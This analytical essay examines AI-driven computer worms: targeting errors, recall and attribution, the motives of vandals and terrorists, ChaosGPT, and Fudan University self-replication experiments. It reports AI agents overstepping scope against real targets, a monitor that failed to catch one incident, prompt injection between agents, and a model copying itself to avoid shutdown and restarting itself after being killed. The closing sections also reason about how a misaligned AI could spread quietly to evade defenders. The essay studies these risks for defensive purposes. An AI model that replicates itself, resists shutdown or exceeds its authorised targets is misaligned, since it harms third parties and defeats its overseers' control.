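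Mythos 5 also became less likely to follow an instruction as it took more steps after reading it. Anthropic replayed moments from the incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, 55% of the time after one further step, and 40% after three. A worm instructed at its release to spare hospitals might take thousands of steps before reaching one. Its owner could repeat the rule before every attack, which would probably help a good deal, but Mythos 5 failed to stop 10% of the time even when it had just read the reminder.

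These results may make AI targeting look worse than it would be in a real attack. The models had false information about their surroundings, and a weapon's owner would presumably give it accurate orders. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the owner's enemies would feed the weapon false information on purpose, and an attacker who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model may also damage the judgement meant to protect the hospitals.

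### One mistake in 1,000

Suppose an AI worm is much better than this and wrongly attacks only one in every 1,000 protected machines it meets. If it meets 500,000, it will hit about 500.

That is only an average. The likely gap between the real number and 500 depends on whether the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one machine doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely.

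| How the errors are related | Average number hit | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 500 | Almost always between 450 and 550 |
| Shared within 1,000 groups of 500 similar machines | 500 | 37% chance of hitting none, 37% of hitting one group, 26% of hitting two or more |
| Shared by all the machines | 500 | 99.9% chance of hitting none, 0.1% of hitting all 500,000 |

Copies of an AI worm would probably make many of the same mistakes, because they would all run the same model or a close relative of it. Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company in four separate runs. If a worm misreads one hospital because of its record-keeping software, it will probably misread other hospitals that use that software.

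AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes more errors of this kind. In July, agents in one of its hacking tests went beyond what the testers had intended in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 such actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in what must have been nine of its 43 runs, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the accounts and used them. We can't turn these numbers into an error rate for a worm, since a run is not an encounter with a protected machine, but they fit poorly with the assumption that errors are independent.

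Shared errors are also harder to discover in advance. An attacker can estimate the rate of independent errors by testing the worm on several thousand machines, but that test will miss shared errors if it happens to leave out the group of machines where they occur.

The estimate of 500 also assumes that the worm encounters each machine only once, but copies of the Toronto worm kept retrying the same machines. If ten copies separately judged every protected machine, the total would rise from 500 to about 5,000. The copies could share a list of machines to leave alone, but then a wrong entry would affect every copy.

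Finally, a worm that enters a protected machine by mistake can spread through the rest of the protected network, as NotPetya did at Maersk, so the first 500 mistakes could lead to many more.

### Capture and recall

An enemy can exploit a rule that makes a worm spare certain machines. If the worm spares hospitals, an army can make its own network look like a hospital's. Someone who captures a copy of the worm can find out exactly which signs it checks for, and could then change its instructions and release it against its original owner.

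An enemy may be able to change what an AI worm does without altering its code, because AI agents sometimes obey instructions hidden in the material they read, a weakness known as prompt injection. The agents in the AISI test tried to exploit this weakness by leaving malicious instructions where other AI systems might read them. A worm that reads its victims' files to decide what to do is exposed to such attacks on every machine it enters.

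A recall order could limit the damage from all these failures, but it needs a channel to reach the worm, and defenders will look for that channel. The Conficker Working Group blocked most of the addresses that worm checked for instructions, without breaking its encryption. Someone unconnected to the attackers triggered WannaCry's kill switch, so an attacker who wants a worm to survive has a reason to leave one out.

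Sending the order to stop could also expose the worm's owner, because large intelligence agencies would be watching for the owner to make contact. A government that had just denied releasing the worm might prefer to let it run.

An expiry date works without contact with the attacker, and Stuxnet had one in its fixed code. But a worm that rewrites itself, as the Toronto worm sometimes did, could drop the date by accident. Its copies might also come to respond differently to a recall order. If an order stopped 99.9% of the copies on two million infected machines, 2,000 would remain. If those doubled every three days and nobody fixed the machines in the meantime, there would be two million again in about a month.

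The worm's owner and its victims could both exploit its need for computing power. In the design that Guan and colleagues describe, copies on small devices send queries to AI models running on captured machines with graphics processors. Shutting down enough of those machines leaves the other copies unable to plan, though their devices stay infected. Defenders could therefore slow the worm without knowing who sent it. The owner could do the same, but would first have to find those machines again.

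### What investigators could still find

Investigators trace many attacks through the contact between hackers and the machines they control. Hackers rent servers and log in to them, and eventually someone makes a mistake. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025), a paper on tracing hackers covertly, lists language settings, keyboard layouts and time zones among the clues to where an attacker comes from. A worm that needs no instructions after its release produces few of these clues, because its owner never has to connect to it again.

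Any channel that lets the owner steer the worm may also lead investigators to the owner. The attackers most afraid of punishment therefore have a reason to build the kind of worm that is hardest to recall.

Investigators would still have other clues. They would learn little from the AI model if it were a popular one that anyone could download, unless the attacker had modified it. They could learn much more from the worm's instructions. An older worm's purpose has to be worked out from its code, but an AI worm may carry instructions in ordinary language. A list of networks to spare would point towards the attacker's allies, though the attacker could write a misleading list. Shared code can also link one attack to another, as it linked Stuxnet to the spying programs Duqu and Flame, but this would be harder with a worm that keeps rewriting its code.

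The choice of victims has also traditionally been a good clue to who launched an attack, but AI weakens it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that agents' actions are partly random and hard to explain even afterwards, which complicates attribution. If an AI worm wrecks a Turkish bank, investigators can't safely infer that its owner had anything against Turkey.

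None of this hides the work done before the release. Somebody had to build the worm, test it and pay for the hardware, and the people who did that can talk. American prosecutors described which GRU officers had built which parts of NotPetya. AI could reduce the number of people involved, which may protect attackers more than the worm's lack of communication with them does.

An attacker who uses a commercial AI service is easier to trace, at least in principle. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, observe that the evidence in such cases is split. The victim sees the attack but not the account behind it, while the AI company has records of the account but doesn't know which of its many sessions to look at. They propose putting the two halves together in four steps:

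1. An authority, such as the police, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. An unusual reference number in a message would do.
2. The agent sends what it has read to the AI company's model, so that the model can decide what to do next.
3. The authority gives the company the marker and the approximate time.
4. The company searches its records for the marker and finds the account.

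A careful attacker could filter out odd reference numbers. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues build the marker from information the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and layout of a web page, so removing it makes the agent perform worse. Both kinds of marker worked well in their experiments. But the method doesn't cover models that run entirely on the attacker's own machines, and it would be little help against a worm like Toronto's, which didn't rely on any AI company.

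Chocron and colleagues also think that existing methods are good enough to investigate any single incident, and that the difficulty is the number of incidents. This should worry the owner of a worldwide worm. A small theft may go unsolved because nobody has time for it, but dozens of governments would assign their best investigators to a worm that had shut down shipping ports and hospitals.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

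After an AI-run attack in July 2026, the victim knew a lot about the attack but not who was responsible. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, when this would usually have taken days. They recognised the general type of software directing the agents but did not know which model it used. They suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any.

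Neither guess was right. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities. One was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed the unusual activity, and the companies made the connection when they got in touch.

This case is a poor guide to how quickly investigators would identify a hostile attacker, who would not have come forward. It is more useful as a warning about misplaced blame, because the models had relayed their traffic through somebody else's account on an unrelated service. An investigator who traced the traffic no further than that account would have accused an innocent person.

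Knowing whose system carried out an attack doesn't show whether anyone ordered it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution into three questions: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deployed its own system, but nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face. If the laboratory had belonged to a rival government, the victims might well have mistaken a failed test for an act of aggression.

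The same paper argues that commanders cannot escape responsibility by blaming the machine. Under its test, which follows the rules of the International Criminal Court, a commander is responsible if they should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out and did not take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones. Someone who released a worm after reading about the incidents of 2026 would have trouble claiming that they did not expect what it did.

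### Would doubt protect the attacker?

Uncertainty about who released NotPetya helped Russia for a time. Most of the governments that eventually blamed Moscow took more than seven months to do so, and by then there was less public pressure to respond. An AI worm could take even longer to attribute, partly because there would be more suspects. If only a handful of states can build a weapon, investigators can rule most of them out, but that is much harder if hundreds of criminal groups could have built it too.

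Governments can act without the kind of proof a court requires, and a worm that was still spreading would push them to act early. They would probably first suspect the countries they already distrust. A state with a record like Russia's or North Korea's might be blamed for a worm it had nothing to do with, and would have no good way to prove its innocence.

Attackers have deliberately tried to get others blamed for their work. The GRU made the software it used against the 2018 Winter Olympics look like the work of North Korean hackers, and researchers exposed the forgery within about a month. That was fast enough for a disrupted opening ceremony, but it would be far too slow if the worm had reached a nuclear-armed state's military computers during a crisis. The state's leaders could not tell from a rival's denial alone whether the rival was responsible.

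Doubt about who released a worm mostly helps the attacker. It delays punishment and may prevent it, and a wrong accusation harms somebody else. The main exception is a state that the victims would suspect anyway. That state could be punished for everything the worm did, including damage the state didn't intend, and it might also be blamed for the next worm. A state already at war gains even less from doubt, because its enemy will assume it was responsible.

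### Believing that the weapon is under control

An attacker who knows that a worm is uncontrollable will release it only if they can accept the likely damage to their own side. An attacker who wrongly thinks they can control it doesn't expect that damage, so they may release it for a much smaller gain.

Suppose a government values an attack at $1 billion and would lose $25 billion at home if the worm got out of control, which is roughly the American share of a $100 billion outbreak. On money alone, the attack looks worthwhile if the chance of losing control is below 4%. Officials who put the chance at 1% calculate an expected loss of $250 million and go ahead. If the true chance is 20%, the expected loss is $5 billion, and they would have cancelled the attack had they known.

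The problem gets worse when several governments have similar weapons. Their estimates of the risk will differ, and the government most likely to attack is the one with the lowest estimate. Estimates that are about right on average do not help much if the most optimistic government acts on its own.

Features meant to keep a worm under control could also make officials more willing to approve it. A lawyer or minister who would have rejected NotPetya might accept a worm that has a rule against attacking hospitals and can be recalled. This matters most in the governments that have been most careful so far, because someone there has to be persuaded before a worm is released.

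Real improvements in control would help, since a worm that spared 99.9% of hospitals would do much less harm than one that spared none. But attackers' confidence may well rise faster than the weapon's reliability, because reliability is hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a worm makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 encounters, its owner would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble the real internet, and nobody can test a worm there without releasing it.

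Anthropic's experience suggests how easily the owner could be wrong. The company had complete records of what its models did and wrote, but its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In July it reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, but later said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. One of its automated monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. An attacker who used a second AI model to supervise a worm might get the same false reassurance.

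No known attacker has yet released a worm because AI made it look controllable, but in 1988 Robert Morris released one after overestimating how well he had limited its spread. His worm checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. He foresaw that administrators might fake the answer to keep the worm out, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. The extra copies built up and brought down thousands of computers.

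## Would terrorists, ideologues or people seeking destruction release one?

Morris meant no harm, but many people released worms after him, and some of them probably intended harm. The best evidence about what individuals will do comes from 1998 to 2008, when a person working alone could still write a worm that reached millions of machines. Of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti analysed, 15 date from that decade. Three came from individuals whom the police later identified (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser), and another five probably came from individuals too. Organised groups released three more, and nobody knows who released the other four.

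The motives are even less certain. In this table of all 17, a worm appears more than once if its motive is in dispute.

| Motive | Clear cases | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mimail, Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry | SoBig, MyDoom |
| Damage to chosen targets | Yaha, NotPetya | Code Red, MyDoom |
| Widespread destruction | None | Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Sasser |
| Showing off skill | None | ILOVEYOU, Sasser |
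| Unknown | Klez, Nimda, SirCam, SQL Slammer, Swen | |

No author on the list clearly wanted widespread destruction. Four may have, but Halstead and Righetti put a question mark beside each. They also reason that the five worms with unknown motives probably weren't meant to make money, since it is hard to see how they could have, so their authors must have wanted to cause havoc or show off. But these authors could also have been curious, or released their worms by accident. If Morris had never been caught, his worm would look like vandalism too. SQL Slammer infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes but carried no payload. Its author may have wanted havoc, or just to see how fast it would spread.

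Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine destructive worms by individuals from 1998 to 2005. The upper figure seems to assume that all five unknown motives were destructive, so four is the safer estimate, though even that may be too high.

Political causes are rare in this record. The Yaha worm is the only clear case from outside a government. A group called the Indian Snakes released it to retaliate against Pakistani hackers who had defaced Indian websites, and it tried to knock Pakistani sites offline. MyDoom may be another case. It attacked Microsoft and SCO, a company then in a legal fight over the free operating system Linux, and some people blamed angry supporters of free software. Both worms were aimed at specific targets, though they infected bystanders' computers to reach them.

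### ILOVEYOU and Sasser

Halstead and Righetti distinguish between harm an attacker wants, harm they expect as a side effect, and harm they don't foresee. They think WannaCry's makers wanted money and expected the economic damage. Melissa's creator said the damage it did by clogging email systems in 1999 was an accident, though it's unclear whether that was true. The distinction helps predict what people will do, because a warning about the harm might stop someone who hadn't foreseen it but would only encourage someone who wanted it.

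ILOVEYOU and Sasser are the two worms whose authors may have wanted to prove their skill. They otherwise had little in common.

| | ILOVEYOU (2000) | Sasser (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila | Sven Jaschan, a German teenager |
| Work needed | About two weeks | About two months |
| How it spread | Victims opened an email attachment | By itself, through a Windows flaw that already had a fix |
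| Machines infected | About 50 million | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Effect | Corrupted documents beyond repair and stole passwords | Flooded networks, but destroyed no data |
| Published loss estimate | $15 billion | $500 million |
| What happened to the author | No trial | A suspended sentence |

De Guzman may have had a motive other than showing off. Twenty years later he told the journalist Geoff White that he had wanted other people's passwords so he could get online without paying, and that he had not expected the worm to spread worldwide. The worm did send passwords back to him, which is consistent with his account. But stealing passwords didn't require corrupting anyone's documents, so he must have wanted, or at least accepted, some destruction.

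Jaschan's Sasser worm had complete control of the machines it infected and could have wiped them all. It destroyed nothing, but many companies had to shut down their systems, and British coastguards went back to paper maps for a while. The harm was probably much greater than Jaschan intended.

Neither man suffered much for releasing his worm. The Philippines had no law against what de Guzman had done, so prosecutors dropped the case, and the law that parliament passed that summer did not apply to earlier acts. Informants turned Jaschan in for a $250,000 reward from Microsoft. A German court gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months because he had written the worm at 17, and a computer security company hired him. Each man risked only about one computer of his own, so he can't have worried about the kind of blowback that governments fear.

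### Why the damage figures are unreliable

The loss estimates in the table come from Tom Johansmeyer, the reinsurance broker who estimated Russia's losses from NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti found their 17 worms in his list of cyber catastrophes. The latest version of the list, in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer 2026), covers 24 events that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected many victims. It draws on 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles with titles like "the worst computer viruses in history".

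Johansmeyer is open about how weak this material is. He had nine estimates for ILOVEYOU, from $7.7 billion to $15.5 billion, and chose $15 billion because three clustered near the top, though he accepted that those three might be copies of one another. The two estimates for Sasser are identical. His only source for Chernobyl, a 1998 virus, gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he settled on $1 billion. One of the estimates for NotPetya is his own off-the-cuff remark at a conference.

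Many of the largest figures trace back to Mi2g, a security firm that never published its method. Halstead and Righetti checked its numbers against a long-running survey of American organisations. From 1999 to 2003, Mi2g's loss figures grew 46-fold, while the survey's grew 1.6-fold. If the survey's growth rate is right, major attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion instead of $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

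The losses per infected machine give the same impression. NotPetya destroyed data and closed factories, and it cost about $15,000 per machine if its total was $10 billion. MyDoom mostly sent email and attacked a few websites, yet Johansmeyer's figure of $38 billion works out to $76,000 for each of about 500,000 infected machines. Some of MyDoom's cost fell on people whose machines it never infected, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

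In an article for The Loop, a political science blog, Johansmeyer estimated that about 93% of the losses from cyber catastrophes occurred between 1998 and 2008. By that estimate, vandals and small-time criminals did far more damage than states have done since. The infection counts support only the weaker claim that individuals could once reach as many machines as states did in 2017, and often more.

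### Would today's vandals go further?

Most of the people who wrote the old worms chose not to destroy data, even though deleting files takes only a few more lines of code once a worm controls a machine. Of the 12 worms that nobody has traced to a state or an organised group, only ILOVEYOU and SirCam were built to damage data. The people behind Code Red, Nimda and Sasser had enough control of their victims' machines to wipe them but didn't.

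There were exceptions. The Chernobyl virus, which Halstead and Righetti leave out because it was not a worm, overwrote hard disks and could stop a computer from starting. Its author, the Taiwanese student Chen Ing-hau, said he had wanted to embarrass antivirus companies that exaggerated how good their products were. In 2004 the Witty worm slowly destroyed data on about 12,000 machines, and nobody knows why its author released it.

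Individuals have also destroyed devices since worms became hard to write. In 2017, someone calling himself the Janitor used a program called BrickerBot to ruin insecure cameras and routers. He claimed to have disabled more than ten million of them, though nobody has confirmed that total, and said he was protecting the internet from criminals who would have hijacked them. BrickerBot was not a worm, but the Janitor is a good example of an ideologue who deliberately did damage on a large scale. In 2019, a hacker who said he was 14 wiped a couple of thousand similar devices with a program called Silex.

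A few changes since 2004 should make people more reluctant to release a worm. Courts take computer crime more seriously, and a talented teenager can earn money legally by reporting flaws to companies. AI may also weaken the wish to show off, since people get little credit for a worm that a model wrote.

But AI also removes the weeks of work that gave earlier authors time to lose interest or reconsider. Someone who was angry for only one evening could not have written Sasser. An author with no worse intentions than Jaschan's could also do much more damage today, even with a worm that only slowed networks down as Sasser did, because hospitals, shops and power companies now depend more on their networks.

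Past worm releases are good evidence that some people will release a worm they can't control, but much weaker evidence that they would do so expecting people to die or an economy to stop. Still, there are so many hobbyist hackers that at least one will have even a very unusual motive.

### Why terrorist groups have not used worms

Nobody has traced a major worm to a terrorist group. Halstead and Righetti add that terrorists would probably have claimed credit if they had released one of the worms of unknown origin.

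The usual explanation is lack of skill. Maura Conway, who studies terrorists' use of the internet, made this the first of three arguments in *Against Cyberterrorism* (Communications of the ACM, 2011). Conway cited a study of 404 members of violent Islamist groups, only eight of whom were known to have trained in computing. A group could hire outside hackers, but it would have no good way to judge their ability, and any of them might be an informer. Conway also noted that terrorists often fail at simpler attacks, such as the car bombs that a group including medical doctors tried to set off in London and Glasgow in 2007.

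Lack of skill is a good explanation for the years since about 2005, but a poor one for the years before. One person wrote ILOVEYOU in about two weeks, so any group with a competent programmer could have written something similar. The study Conway cited is best known for finding that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with programmers and a record of mass murder, did not release a worm in the years when that was easiest. The cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), its leader had come to believe that the cult must set off the apocalypse. In 2000, Japanese police discovered that companies linked to the cult had written software for government agencies and dozens of businesses. By then the leader was in prison and the cult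 said it had given up violence, so the absence of a worm isn't strong evidence that such groups would hold back.

Conway's other two arguments are about publicity. Terrorists want spectacular pictures, which a failed computer doesn't provide. They also want everyone to know that an attack was deliberate. On 11 September 2001, the second plane removed any doubt about the first, but a power cut caused by hackers might look like an ordinary fault. For this reason, Conway rejected a former White House official's suggestion that terrorists could easily have been behind Nimda and Code Red.

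A worm is harder to mistake for an accident than a power cut is. It can put a message on every screen it reaches, as NotPetya did, and a group could prove its claim by publishing details of the code before anyone else had seen it. The lack of dramatic pictures is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2011. When ransomware led Colonial to shut its pipeline, news channels showed drivers queuing for petrol. But a message on a screen doesn't prove who sent it. Code Red left "Hacked by Chinese!" on websites, and its author is still unknown. Queues for petrol also frighten people less than a massacre does, so a group that can get a gun or a truck has little reason to prefer a worm.

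A panel described in HSToday's *Counterterrorism 2026* thought that technology was giving small groups more reach and "plausible deniability". The extra reach would be useful to terrorists, but deniability is much more useful to a state sponsor than to a group that wants credit for the attack.

A worm would also hurt the people a group claims to fight for. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) points out that the Irish Republican Army would not have advanced its claim to Northern Ireland by wrecking global society, and that Islamic State wanted to govern the Middle East. The poorest countries often have the oldest software and the fewest people to repair it, so a worm released by a jihadist group might do its worst damage to Muslims. The prospect of harming its own side would not stop every group. In 2005 al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, warned the head of its Iraqi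 branch that killing Shia civilians was reducing support for the movement, but the branch continued to kill them.

Terrorists depend on the same networks as everyone else. *Cyber Capabilities of Terrorist Organizations* finds that they use them mainly for encrypted communication and similar support work, rather than for attacks. In 2015 Islamic State was producing more than 1,100 items of propaganda a month, and its supporters had at least 50,000 Twitter accounts, according to Conway in *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat?* A worm that brought down websites and phones would have cut the group off from its recruits. Losing contact with recruits matters less to a small cell that only wants to carry out one last attack.

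That later chapter gave reasons to take the threat seriously. Islamic State had attracted at least two fairly skilled hackers from Britain, and Conway suggested that a group could ask sympathisers online to carry out cyberattacks, just as Islamic State had inspired strangers to drive vehicles into crowds. But the group's best-known hacks were of Twitter accounts, including that of the US military's Central Command. American drones killed both hackers in 2015. Conway still knew of no major terrorist attack on computer systems.

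Jihadists' cyberattacks have remained modest. The Cyber Jihad Movement, which GNET (2026) reports pledged allegiance to al-Qaeda in August 2025, is known mainly for flooding American and European websites with traffic until they stop working. Its existence shows that jihadists are willing to attack computers, so a lack of interest can't be the whole reason they haven't done worse. According to the radio station WFMD, American intelligence agencies said in 2026 that al-Qaeda and Islamic State had become much less able to carry out complex attacks of any kind.

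AI could fill part of that gap. Using an open-weight model instead of hiring hackers would remove the risk that they inform on the group, which was one of Conway's concerns, but a group with no experts would still struggle to judge the model's work. Followers of extremist groups regularly ask how AI could help them plan attacks, and a study covered in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) suggests that about a third of chatbots might help if asked in the right way. Jihadists also distrust these tools. In April 2025, an Islamic State media group published a guide that warned about privacy and data collection, according to BISI's *ISIS’s Adoption of Generative AI Tools*. Running a model on the group's own computer would avoid most of those dangers.

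Broekaret and Clarke describe how extremists have so far used AI for propaganda, radicalisation and planning. Fortune (2025) described militants' potential use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons as more worrying than malicious code. Such weapons kill people directly, which fits what these groups have wanted in the past.

Of the four explanations, AI is most likely to remove lack of skill. The other three would remain, and they apply more strongly to a worm that spreads everywhere than to an attack on one hospital or water company. A terrorist group that became good at hacking would therefore probably start with specific targets. The exceptions are groups with no supporters to protect and no plans to govern anyone.

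### Who would choose a worm to end the world?

Torres looked for people who might destroy the world if they had the means. They include apocalyptic believers who think the world must end in order to be saved, future ecoterrorists who want humanity gone for the sake of other species, and people like school shooters, who want to kill as many others as they can before they die. Negative utilitarians, who think morality should aim to minimise suffering, are another group. Some versions of their view seem to imply that ending humanity would be good, since nobody would be left to suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has openly adopted negative utilitarianism.

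Torres also argues that each type would want a different weapon. A negative utilitarian would want one that kills everybody or nobody, because leaving billions of injured survivors would add to the suffering. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a later work, distinguishes four aims such people might have. A computer worm suits some of these aims much better than others.

| Aim | Who has held it | Would a worm help? |
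|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front, which called humanity a "virus" | No, because nearly everyone would survive |
| Killing a large part of humanity | RISE, which wanted a small enlightened group to repopulate the Earth | Very little, because most deaths would be indirect |
| A world war | Aum Shinrikyo | Perhaps, if one nuclear power blamed another for it |
| The collapse of civilisation | Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber | Yes, if it did enough damage |

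An uncontrollable worm is poorly suited to Aum's aim of starting a war. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how terrorists might trick a nuclear-armed state into believing it was under attack, for example by feeding false signals to its early-warning systems. That requires precision and good timing, which attackers give up when they release a worm they can't control. Such a worm might start a war by accident, but someone who wanted a war could not rely on it.

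Kaczynski is the most plausible example of someone who would release such a weapon. He killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial society. Torres suggests that someone like him might choose nuclear weapons or an engineered disease. But by the same reasoning, a computer worm would suit him better, because it damages machines and leaves forests and animals alone. He would not have objected to using a computer, since he wrote in his manifesto that revolutionaries may use modern technology as long as they use it to attack the technological system. Damage to his own country's networks would not have deterred him either, because their collapse was part of what he wanted.

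A worm would probably do less damage than someone seeking destruction wants. Even the $100 billion outbreak that Halstead and Righetti imagine would cost about 0.1% of one year's world output, and Johansmeyer concludes that no cyberattack in 25 years has changed a society. An AI worm that kept adapting for months could do more, though nobody knows how much. But people decide whether to release a worm based on what they think it will do, and those who read that AI could bring down civilisation may believe it.

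The lone killers on Torres's list have less reason to choose a worm. They usually attack people they can see, often at a place they know, whereas a worm's victims would be strangers whose deaths would be hard to count. But an attacker who expects to die doesn't fear prison, and wouldn't be deterred by most of what restrains other attackers.

Kallenborn and Ackerman explain why such people have done so little harm on a global scale. Among eight billion people, a few will almost certainly want to end the world, but someone acting alone has rarely had the means. A group has more skill and money, but its members must share the same extreme aim, and very few ideologies can persuade people to do that. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will threaten humanity's survival in the near future. Their conclusion doesn't apply to worms, which need far less skill than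 a disease that could kill everyone. An extremist also no longer has to persuade anyone to help if AI agents can do the work of a group.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, an anonymous user asked an AI agent to destroy humanity. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a version of Auto-GPT, a free program released about a week earlier that let OpenAI's GPT-4 set its own tasks and carry them out. Its other goals were to establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user let it run without approving each step and posted a video of the results.

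The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons and read about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It tried to recruit a second AI agent, which declined. It also posted threats on Twitter, which later suspended the account, but it harmed no one.

This proves that at least one person will give an AI agent a destructive goal, and someone did so within days. It provides almost no evidence about whether they wanted the agent to succeed. The video looks like a stunt, and a would-be Kaczynski would have no reason to post one. The user could reasonably assume that GPT-4 couldn't kill anyone, and many people who would type those goals into a harmless program would be horrified if it carried them out.

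The stunt was safe because the model wasn't capable enough to cause harm, so the user didn't need to be careful. Someone who tried the same thing with an open-weight model and software like the Toronto worm's might release a working weapon while still thinking it was a joke.

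## Could an AI system spread itself without being told to?

A person typed in ChaosGPT's goals and let it run. An AI system could also spread without being told to, in three ways. An attacker might release an AI worm that then departs from its instructions, for example by attacking networks the attacker told it to avoid. An AI agent doing legitimate work might spread to other machines because that helps it finish the job. Or a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend, might spread to keep running or to gain resources.

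The damage could look much the same in each case, but different things would hold the system back.

| Possible restraint | Worm that departs from its orders | Agent that spreads to finish a task | Misaligned AI that spreads for its own ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison and sanctions | Affect its owner, before release | Affect the company running it | No effect |
| Detection | Matters if it would end the attack | Matters if it would end the task | Matters a great deal |
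| Loss of computing power | Matters if it would end the attack | Matters if it would end the task | Matters a great deal |
| Damage to the networks it runs on | Little effect, since damage is often the aim | Matters if the task needs those networks | Matters a great deal |
| Instructions and safety training | Weak, if the attacker has stripped out the training | Probably the strongest restraint | Weak, since they have already failed |

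### Which threats would still work?

The threat of prison or sanctions can deter people, but not an AI worm. The police can arrest someone for what their worm did against orders, which might make a cautious attacker hold back. But that threat deters only attackers who expect the worm to disobey, and nothing that happens to the owner after the release changes what the worm does.

A company whose agent spreads by mistake is easier to influence. It has customers and assets to lose, it doesn't want the damage, and it can usually switch the agent off. The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter the agent, but it gives the company a good reason to watch its agents closely.

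A misaligned AI has nobody in charge of it to punish, but it needs machines to run on. Defenders who find its copies can delete them, fix the security flaws it used and cut off its computing power. A system that plans ahead would try to avoid this, whether or not it feels anything like fear.

However, a system can respond to the threat of detection by hiding instead of stopping. The threat also gets weaker as the system spreads, because deleting one copy out of a thousand achieves very little. Defenders seriously endanger the system only when they can remove copies faster than it makes new ones.

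### Quiet spread or destruction?

A misaligned AI would usually have a stronger reason than any government to avoid destroying things. A state that releases a worm may lose some of its own computers, but an AI running on other people's computers could lose every machine it runs on. The AI would also depend on electricity, internet connections and the people who maintain them.

Destruction also gets copies noticed sooner. Suppose each copy makes another every ten days until defenders remove it. If they take 30 days on average to find and remove a copy, each one makes three others, and the population grows. If wiping files cuts that to five days, each one makes only half a copy on average, and the population dies out. Copies that happen to be quieter will therefore outlast the others, even if the system doesn't understand why.

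Even a quiet system could use up computing power that its victims need, steal money or passwords to get more of it, and be able to do damage later. Anyone who captured a copy might also turn it into a weapon.

Destruction would make more sense for a system that defenders had already found. It would have less to gain from hiding, and it might wipe the tools they were using to remove it or threaten further damage to make them stop. Most phones and office computers can't run a large AI model, so the system could wipe them without losing computing power, though this would still attract attention. For some systems, destruction might be the aim, as it would be for one whose user had given it ChaosGPT's goals.

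A system with no destructive aim could also do damage, as the Morris worm did. In one laboratory experiment, an AI model deleted the files on another machine to make room for its own copy.

### Copying on request at Fudan University

That experiment was one of several at Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. The researchers told each system to replicate itself as a new running copy and gave it ten attempts. "No human intervention" in the title means that nobody helped a system after it received its instructions.

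The researchers also gave each system login details for the second machine, a sealed-off environment on the same server, so it didn't have to break in. A copy counted only if the new model and the software directing it were both running and answered a greeting. The two best systems succeeded in 70% of their attempts. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

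Pan and colleagues then tried other situations with a single model, Qwen2.5-72B.

| What the researchers asked for | What the model did | Did it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system running and preserve its work during an upgrade | Put the old version on another server | Yes, though nobody had asked it to |
| Replicate onto a machine with missing software, occupied network ports or too little disk space | Installed the software, stopped other programs and deleted files | Yes |
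| Stop anyone from killing its process | Set up a background program that restarted it | No |

The last of these is the experiment about avoiding shutdown, which the researchers ran once. They told the model to protect itself. When they killed its process, a new one started immediately, but on the same machine.

In the upgrade experiment, the model came up with the idea of making a copy on its own. It had read in a file that the old version would be shut down for good and replaced by a new one. The model reasoned that this would interrupt ongoing work, and it made a complete copy of the old version elsewhere. Pan and colleagues describe this as a spontaneous act caused by a conflict between the model's goal and what people wanted.

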